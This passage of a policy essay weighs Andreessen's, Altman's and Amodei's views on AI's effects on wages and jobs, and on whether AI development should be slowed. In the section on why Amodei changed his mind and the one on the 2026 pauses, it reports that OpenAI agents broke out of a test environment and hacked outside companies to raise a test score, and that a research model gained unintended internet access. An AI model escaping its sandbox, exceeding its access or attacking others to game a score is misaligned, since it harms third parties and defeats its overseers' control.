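Data centers' effect on electricity bills varies by place. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available when customers need them. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for the following year, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centers. Yet researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states with growing demand tended to have smaller price increases,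 because they spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Data centers probably raise bills most where spare capacity has run out.

Much of the money spent on AI goes to the companies that supply the hardware. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, Xinhua, November 2026), so it kept 56 cents of every dollar as profit. Nordhaus's average innovator would lose about half its advantage in three years, but Nvidia has kept roughly half its revenue or more as profit since 2023. These percentages measure different things, because Nvidia's customers may value the chips at far more than they pay, but they do show that competition has been slow to reduce profits at this point in the supply chain. Anthropic, which rents huge amounts of computing power, was still reporting heavy losses when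 it filed for a stock market listing.

### Comparative advantage with numbers

Andreessen says that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The economist David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in 1817. It works because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

Suppose a worker can write one report or settle two customer complaints in an hour, and used to charge $40 for a report. In an hour of computing, an AI can now write ten such reports or settle five complaints. That hour costs $20, so each report costs $2.

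The AI is better at both writing reports and settling complaints, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to settle one complaint, while the worker could write only half a report. Both sides gain if the worker handles the complaints. When the worker settles two complaints instead of writing one report, the AI has 24 more minutes of computing time, enough to write four reports.

The worker can now earn at most $8 an hour, down from $40, because no customer will pay more than the AI charges, which is $2 for a report and $4 for settling a complaint. Ricardo's principle identifies which job the worker should choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay any minimum wage.

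An hour's pay used to buy one report and now buys four, so in one respect the worker is richer. Someone who bought only things AI makes would be much better off. But rent of $1,600 a month, which used to take 40 hours of work, would now take 200, more than a full-time job provides. Andreessen's optimism about falling prices is justified for this worker only if housing and food also become much cheaper.

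Pay also depends on how scarce computing power is. In the table, the AI's speed stays the same and only the price of computing changes.

| Price of an hour of computing | AI's price per report | AI's price per complaint | Most the worker can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| $20 | $2 | $4 | $8 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.80 |

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that comparative advantage could let people keep well-paid jobs, as in the top row. If computing power is scarce and AI has more valuable work to do, it will be too expensive to use for everything else. This protects workers less as AI gets cheaper, and Altman wants to end the scarcity, while Andreessen wants to drive intelligence to infinity. At Altman's rate of a tenfold price fall each year, the worker would go from the top row to the bottom in two years.

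People who warn that AI could leave humans without work often cite horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some farm work, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The comparison is too gloomy because people can vote, own property and learn new jobs, but it does show that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee employment.

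Andreessen also argues that technology must raise wages because wages follow workers' marginal productivity, and he cites 300 years of history. Marginal productivity is the output that one more worker adds, and it can fall even as average output per worker rises. If a factory installs a machine that needs only one attendant, output per worker rises sharply, but a second attendant adds nothing.

The history is also less smooth than he suggests. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages caught up later, but many people worked their whole lives before that happened.

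Amodei accepts that automation has usually helped workers in the end. When machines took over American farming, people moved to factories and later to offices. He doubts AI will follow the same pattern, because it is advancing faster and covers a far wider range of abilities. A graduate who can't find a job in finance might normally try consulting or law, but AI could disrupt all three at once. AI may also be good at any new jobs that appear.

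Amodei also expects little lasting protection from the parts of a job that AI can't yet do, because AI companies look for such gaps and train the next model to fill them. He thinks physical work will protect people only for a while, since AI will help develop robots.

Altman is calmer, writing in *The Intelligence Age* that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" (quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*). One reason he suggests in *The Gentle Singularity* is that people care what other people think and do but care little about machines. This could keep some kinds of work valuable indefinitely. But people may have things to do without being paid for them, and he also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear.

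### What economic models assume

Economists' forecasts differ enormously, mostly because they start from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known argument that AI's economic effects will be small. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cut the cost of these tasks by about 14%, productivity would rise by only 0.66% over the decade. The calculation is sound, but the inputs came from studies of much weaker models. If AI took over 40% of tasks and cut their cost by 40%, the same method would give a gain of 16%. Acemoglu also left out most of what the three essays emphasize, including new scientific discoveries.

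Charles Jones expects more from AI, but slowly, because weak links hold back growth. They also affect pay, because when machines make some tasks plentiful, people with the skills for the remaining tasks become scarce and can charge more. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, the productivity of machines relative to people more than quadruples in 50 years. People can still gain as long as production needs something that only they can do.

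In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can perform increasingly demanding tasks over time. In their model, automation lowers wages by making labor less scarce, but it also encourages people to build more machines, which makes workers more productive at the remaining tasks. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is faster.

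| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| A constant share of the remaining tasks becomes automatic each year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise forever |
| AI can do every task within 20 years | Grows much faster | Rise, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| AI can do every task within five years | Grows fastest | Collapse sooner |
| AI suddenly takes over many tasks, but a long list of harder ones remains | Jumps | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

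Wages can collapse before full automation. Korinek writes in his summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), that they may fall even if full automation never arrives, provided that automation runs far enough ahead of investment. This is a problem for Altman's view, because steady progress toward new jobs could include a decade of falling pay.

The model has one household that owns all the machines and does all the work, so that household gains more as an owner than it loses as a worker. Real households differ in how much they own. A family with a large share portfolio could do very well in the third scenario, while one that lives on its wages could be ruined. Because the model leaves out these differences, it can show that wages fall but not which households suffer as a result.

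Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In his 2025 model, AI eventually performs all the work that growth depends on, and a person's wage approaches the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. That wage need not be low at first. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, so that capacity would match about 10 million brains, compared with some 3.5 billion workers. If capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains of all those workers in about eight and a half years.

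The paper also relaxes Restrepo's assumption that all tasks take about the same amount of computation to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, can take a machine far more computation than tasks people find hard, such as algebra. If that remains true, plumbers could keep earning good wages long after accountants' wages have fallen.

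Workers can also get a smaller share of the economy and still be better off. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use data from 12 industrialized countries to argue that this has often happened. For example, if output grows from 100 to 150 while workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, their income rises from 60 to 75. In the United States, the share of income going to pay and benefits fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4%, according to figures from Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal* cited in Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. That decline mostly predates modern AI. It shows that owners have been gaining faster than workers, but not whether wages will fall.

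### Jobs since ChatGPT

Payroll data show no sign of mass unemployment from AI so far, but young people in some office jobs appear to be struggling. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

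Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment was flat or growing in occupations where people use it to assist workers. Base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample also has too many large firms. Their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), still gives reasons to suspect AI. The gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology companies.

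Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, though total employment had not noticeably dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI barely affects, which suggests that a weak economy explains part of the decline there and perhaps part of the declines in other countries.

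So far the evidence best fits Altman's view, since he expected most jobs to change slowly. Andreessen can point to rising overall employment. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. If the American gap kept widening at its recent pace, it would reach about 35% by mid-2030, which is serious but well short of half. But Amodei expects the pace to increase, and data on 2025 models are of little use for predicting the effects of much better ones.

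### Services that need people

Cheap goods can make services more expensive. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in 1966, using the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play Beethoven as it did in 1800. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they will take better-paid work elsewhere.

Suppose factory workers become twice as productive and their hourly pay rises from $20 to $40. A barber still cuts two heads of hair an hour. If the barber's pay also doubles, the labor cost of a haircut rises from $10 to $20, while that of a factory product stays the same. A factory worker can still pay for a haircut with half an hour's work, so people whose pay has doubled are no worse off, but a pensioner on a fixed income can buy fewer haircuts.

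American prices fit this pattern. Since 2000, the official price index for televisions has fallen by more than 95%, partly because statisticians adjust it for better picture quality, while the index for hospital services has more than tripled. Andreessen blames regulation for rising prices in health care and education. Regulation probably explains some of the increase, but haircuts have also become more expensive, and barber licensing is unlikely to explain most of that.

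AI could break the pattern by doing part of the work, such as a nurse's paperwork. It could also break it in a worse way, by taking over office jobs and leaving many people to look for work as carers and teaching assistants. Care would then become cheaper because carers earned less, and the households paying for it would gain at the carers' expense.

People may keep some jobs because customers or voters insist on it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic" jobs and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after machines can do everything. This is close to Altman's hope, but it depends on people with money spending much of it on work done by other people.

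### Basic income and other remedies

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Andreessen objects that it would make people "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", because people are meant to be useful, productive and proud. Altman helped fund one of the best tests of this objection.

The research group OpenResearch recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 of them at random and gave them $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the findings on employment in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024).

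People who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share in the labor force was two percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, they earned about $1,500 less a year. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no clear increase in education, except perhaps among the youngest.

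These results disappoint anyone who expected the money to help people retrain for better work, but they don't support Andreessen's comparison of recipients to zoo animals. The great majority of recipients who would have worked without the money still worked, and even after the loss of earnings, recipients were about $10,000 a year better off than the comparison group.

The trial is weaker evidence about a world in which AI has taken over most jobs, because recipients could still find work and knew the payments would end. Too few people took part to affect local wages, rents or taxes. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, and no trial can show how people would react to the taxes needed to fund it. If employers no longer needed people, Andreessen's deeper worry, that people need to feel useful, would apply with or without a basic income, though the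 payments would at least leave them with money.

Altman has also suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI use. It would help people who have ideas but lack the means to build them. It would be a poor source of income, because its market value would fall as quickly as the price of AI. At Altman's rate of a tenfold fall each year, an allowance worth $100 this year would sell for $10 next year. The national fund he proposed in 2021 would instead hold shares, so citizens would gain as the companies grew.

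Amodei wants progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also suggests that rich companies could keep paying employees who no longer add economic value. He regards all his proposals as ways to gain time. Continued pay might work at Anthropic, but it would do nothing for people whose employers go bankrupt or people who never got a first job. The Stanford data suggest that the main concern is the people who never got a first job.

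Andreessen would instead try to lower costs by removing the rules that restrict building, health care and education. This idea deserves more credit than his critics usually give it. The worker in the example above struggled with rent, and allowing more homes in the city would help them more than another fall in the price of AI. But cheaper housing alone could not make up for a wage of 80 cents an hour.

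Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains in a world heading for AGI, but society would give up a growing share of output. A government could in principle let automation proceed and use taxes to share the extra output, which would leave everyone with more. The choice therefore depends partly on whether people trust governments to keep sharing the extra output.

### Poor countries

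Most of these plans would keep the money in rich countries. An American fund that taxes American companies would pay American citizens, even if some of the companies' revenue came from Kenya.

Amodei is the only one of the three who treats whether poor countries share in the gains as a central problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests that AI could invent treatments that are easy to deliver, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, or find ways to change the mosquitoes that carry the disease. He also imagines AI finance ministers who advise on growth, and points out that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without charity.

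Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that is highly effective at preventing HIV, cost about $28,000 a year in the United States when regulators approved it in 2025. Charities and generic manufacturers then agreed on a price of about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries, starting in 2027. This supports Amodei's view that health benefits can spread quickly. But the low price came from a license and organized funding rather than from lower discovery costs, and the license excluded middle-income countries such as Brazil.

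AI itself is harder to reach. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and only about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet. Many people who come online use a cheap phone to do it, so the shortage of phones under $200 hurts them most. Even if using a chatbot costs nearly nothing, that doesn't help someone who has no device.

Poor countries could also lose the advantage that made others rich, which is that foreign companies can hire their workers for less. In the Philippines, about 1.8 million people work in call centers and other outsourced office jobs. If AI can answer a call for a few cents, low wages will no longer attract companies that need calls answered. Amodei acknowledges the danger but offers no solution to it when he describes his dream of 20% annual growth.

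### What data would settle the dispute

Average income could be misleading, because it will rise if AI doubles output and makes its owners rich, even if most people's pay falls. A better measure is what the median worker can buy with an hour's wage, using a price index that weights rent, food and care by their share of ordinary budgets. A rise in this measure through 2030 in occupations exposed to AI, with employment holding up, would support Andreessen, while a fall during rapid output growth would support Amodei.

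Whether AI is responsible is harder to establish. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how researchers combine estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records. These estimates measure what AI could do or what people ask it to do, not whether a particular employer has changed its hiring. Amodei asks governments for frequent, detailed data on which companies use AI. Linking such data to payrolls would help, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't. For example, a growing company may buy more AI and also hire more people.

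Large employers could solve this by introducing AI at randomly chosen offices first and comparing hiring, pay and prices there with those at offices that get it later. To test whether Nordhaus's figure holds for AI, economists would also need to know how much customers save and how quickly profits shrink at chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers. Developers have much of that information but publish little of it.

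## Whether AI should be slowed, and who decides

Slowing AI harms people by delaying cures and cheap goods. Andreessen thinks this harm rules out any slowdown. Altman wants to manage the dangers while building, and lately also wants to build more slowly at the riskiest points. Amodei now wants a substantial slowdown, which he still called untenable in January 2026.

### The argument that delay kills

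Andreessen needs three premises to reach his conclusion that slowing AI is "a form of murder":

1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing AI postpones this, so people die whom AI would have saved.
3. Causing a death by preventing a rescue is as bad as killing.

The first two premises are factual claims. Fortune (2023) questioned the second by asking whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Most proposals would slow the training of the most capable new models, and hospitals and drug companies could keep using the existing ones. But if the big cures need powerful AI, as Amodei thinks, slower training would delay them.

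The third premise is moral, and it can mean two things. If Andreessen means that failing to save someone is murder, he condemns nearly every rich person, himself included, since the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that a donation of roughly $5,000 to the best health charities saves a life. More plausibly, he means only that blocking a rescue is worse than not attempting one, so a regulator who blocks a cure is like someone who holds back a lifeguard.

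But murder also requires an intention to kill, which a cautious regulator does not have. The narrower reading also applies to people who block safety rules. Yet *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a blog post, points out that Andreessen says nothing comparable about deaths that result from a lack of oversight.

### What the Precautionary Principle says

Andreessen blames much of the delay on the Precautionary Principle, which he calls "deeply immoral". The name covers rules of very different strength. The mild version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. It holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against it. The strong version requires innovators to show in advance that their product is safe. Regulators apply something close to this to new medicines,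 but not to most software.

Andreessen claims that the precautionary principle would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. This is a fair criticism of the strong version if that version demands proof of no harm at all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects that such a rule forbids every option, because refusing a technology can also kill people. The mild version escapes both objections because it asks whether a precaution is worth its cost.

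Andreessen also says that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. This is doubtful, because West German officials developed it in the early 1970s largely for air pollution policy, while their government was promoting nuclear power.

The blog post *Marc Andreessen for the Tough-Guy Techno-Right* (2023) asks whether Andreessen objects to limits on lead in the air, arsenic in drinking water or untested drugs. It suggests that he would probably accept some limits and wants fewer of them, which would make his position an ordinary political view about how much to regulate rather than a grand principle.

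Precaution can be brief, although with nuclear power it has lasted for decades. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain genetic engineering experiments. They agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California, and work resumed. Patients were using insulin from engineered bacteria by 1982. It helped that the biologists had decided what would end the halt, a step Andreessen says people who fear AI seldom take.

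### Counting the lives

The factual side of the argument can be tested with rough numbers. Suppose that delaying AI by a year leads to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented, about a third of all deaths worldwide in a year. The expected number of lives the delay saves is the reduction in extinction risk times 8.2 billion, roughly the number of people alive now. The lives saved equal the lives lost if the delay lowers the risk by 20 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.25 percentage points. Any larger reduction saves lives overall, even without counting future generations.

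| Lives lost to a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 percentage points |
| 5 million | 0.06 |
| 20 million | 0.24 |
| 62 million (roughly everyone who dies in a year) | 0.76 |

These inputs are illustrative, but the last row is close to an upper limit. Even if AI could end death on the day it arrived, waiting a year would be worthwhile if the delay lowered the risk by one percentage point.

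Counting years of life instead of lives favors delay even more. If a cure gives the average patient 15 more years, while extinction would take more than 40 from the average person, delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.09 percentage points to offset the 20 million deaths. Andreessen could reply that AI will let patients live much longer than that, but extinction would take those extra years from everyone too.

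Whether a year's delay is justified depends most on how large the risk is and how much of it the delay could remove. If the risk is 5%, removing a twentieth of it would be enough to justify losing 20 million lives to the delay. If the risk is 0.1%, even removing all of it would not be enough. Andreessen's conclusion therefore follows from his belief that the risk is close to zero, and calling the deaths "murder" does not strengthen his argument.

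If only one company slowed down, few people would die as a result, because its rivals would deliver most of the same cures. But the slowdown might also prevent little harm, and it could leave a less careful company in the lead.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against higher incomes rather than cures. He considers an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep their gains. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten times their annual consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times, so they would use the AI at first.

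How long people should run the AI depends on how much getting richer improves their well-being. Nobody can measure this precisely, and small differences in it lead to very different policies. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise their incomes about 50-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

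Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra possessions. Andreessen and Amodei are therefore right to rely on medicine in their arguments, since it justifies taking risks better than cheap goods do.

People would also keep getting richer without AI, only more slowly. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends the model, finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. After its code was corrected in August 2025, it also found that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

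Spending on safety might achieve some of what a delay would. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that even with no weight on future generations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending against catastrophes. On these arguments, people have reason to worry about extinction even if they don't hold unusual views about the distant future. But the arguments don't show that spending can improve safety quickly enough to make a slowdown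 unnecessary.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well governments oversee them. If he is right, the important number in the calculation above is how much risk people can remove in the time they gain.

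That is also why he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so safety researchers would have learned little from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models in "an extra year or two".

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting a slowdown now. The first is that AI has been doing more of the work of improving AI, and he thinks progress has been much faster since about the summer. The second is a July incident in which, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity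 test. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law hinders such agreements. Democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, while continuing to keep advanced chips from China.

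In November, Amodei outlined a law that would add risk assessments, audits and a "speed limit". Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The faster AI research moves, the more this wait would slow it proportionally. A 90-day wait would extend a six-month development period to nine months. If AI cut development to one month, the same wait would extend it to four. The real effect would be smaller because companies could do other work during the wait.

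Amodei still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would like to gain a year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. For his plan to work, either chip controls have to widen that lead or China has to slow down too. The White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that agreement does not cover the pace of development.

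Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice can make the risks very small. He also doubts Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety measures to attract staff and customers. Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, so it also pushes its rivals to build faster. Amodei admits the tension but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

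### The pauses of 2026

The July break-in changed Altman's tone. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He also told reporters he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI (Axios).

OpenAI paused some of its work twice more. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

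These pauses fit Altman's belief in learning from what goes wrong, and they show that a leading company can stop for a week or two and recover. They also show the weakness of his approach, since the September pause came only after a model had got further than OpenAI intended.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei says no incident caused it. The company put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also trying out its own speed limit of 14 days, which is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

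In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One reason to expect a small effect is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and so does its rivals' training.

A three-day delay would do relatively little harm even by Andreessen's reasoning. If a year's delay causes 20 million deaths, three days cause about 160,000, and lowering the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points would save about as many lives in expectation. Better security for the model could plausibly lower the risk by that much. But to gain a year or two, companies would need hundreds of such delays, or an agreement that covers every company.

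Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, by then listed on the stock market, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise doesn't support the idea that losing six weeks would do a company too much harm.

### Lobbying and political money

Andreessen has gone furthest in trying to turn his views into policy. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his firm, a16z, helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and successfully pushed for a presidential order against state AI laws. Johnston wrote the article, a survey of the firm's most notorious investments, for the Midas Project, a critical campaign group. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the super PAC $25 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an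 opposing group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

The companies' positions on legislation follow a similar pattern.

| Proposal | a16z | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), which would have required safety plans and increased liability for catastrophes | Opposed it | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
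| A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Supported it | Wanted one federal framework in place of many state rules | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025), which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans | Warned that state AI laws might violate the Constitution | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Endorsed it |

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws. SB 53 became law.

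Altman's position has changed the most. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", and in 2026 he was discussing a slower pace with the White House. His defenders can argue that he responded to events, while his critics can argue that he asked for licensing when it was a distant prospect and objected once Congress might have acted.

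Andreessen and Horowitz said in 2024 that they would support any candidate who backed their agenda for startups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (June 2026) argued that President Trump was shutting AI down, and that the two investors had really wanted access and power. "Shutting down" was an exaggeration. The administration had started to act as a gatekeeper after Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit hidden security flaws, but by September the White House was again telling companies to press ahead.

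### Whether safety talk protects the leaders

In Andreessen's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, chief executives who ask for regulation want to keep competitors out. Karpf makes a related point from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was winning the race, so a freeze would favor it.

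*Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* rejects this suspicion and presents Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what he sees coming. Sincerity is hard to judge from outside, so it makes more sense to look at whom the rules would burden. Amodei's positions are not what a bootlegger would ask for. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly every startup from them. A speed limit on AI that improves AI would most restrict the company whose AI is best at AI research. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability just by complying with a new law.

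The charge of self-interest fits other parts of Amodei's program better. A limit on the overall pace of AI development could keep the companies in roughly their current order, and chip controls weaken Chinese competitors whose models people can download for free. Amodei could support both policies for good reasons and still profit from them.

So many employees of AI companies share the concern about safety that it is also hard to call it a plan by their chief executives. In July, 1,134 people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere in the industry asked the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They said competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. However, OpenAI helped with the wording of the letter, so it was not entirely independent of management.

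### The antitrust dispute

If no company can slow down alone, companies have to do it together, which may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve a product more slowly could be one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had publicly supported a slowdown and that this amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

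The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed, and similar opinions from several executives are weak evidence of an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that parallel behavior alone is not enough even to bring such a case. Anthropic's six-week delay also looks like a decision it made by itself, which antitrust law generally allows.

A real agreement to slow down would be harder to defend under antitrust law, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional engineers' rule against competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that privately agreed to train more slowly would risk a similar ruling.

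Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can share alignment research without agreeing on a pace of development, but a joint slowdown probably does need permission. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its collection *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself, since companies don't collude by obeying a law.

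### Markets, companies or governments

Andreessen would leave the pace of AI to markets. But prices poorly reflect a small chance of a catastrophe that would fall mostly on people outside the transaction. Lawsuits normally make companies pay for harming others, which is impossible if the damage exceeds the company's value or nobody survives to sue. Andreessen answers that this danger is imaginary, so his case for markets again depends on his estimate of the risk. In practice he also relies on government, both to beat China and to overrule the states.

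Altman has said that society should set broad limits, but so far OpenAI has decided when to stop and start again. Amodei wants elected governments to set binding rules, outside evaluators to check on companies, and an alliance of democracies to negotiate from a position of strength. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and Amodei partly agrees, since he wants the law to require other companies to accept evaluators. But Amodei chose which evaluators to invite first, wrote the principles for the law, and decided how long Anthropic would wait.

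For now, the American government has mostly left the decision to the companies. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules.

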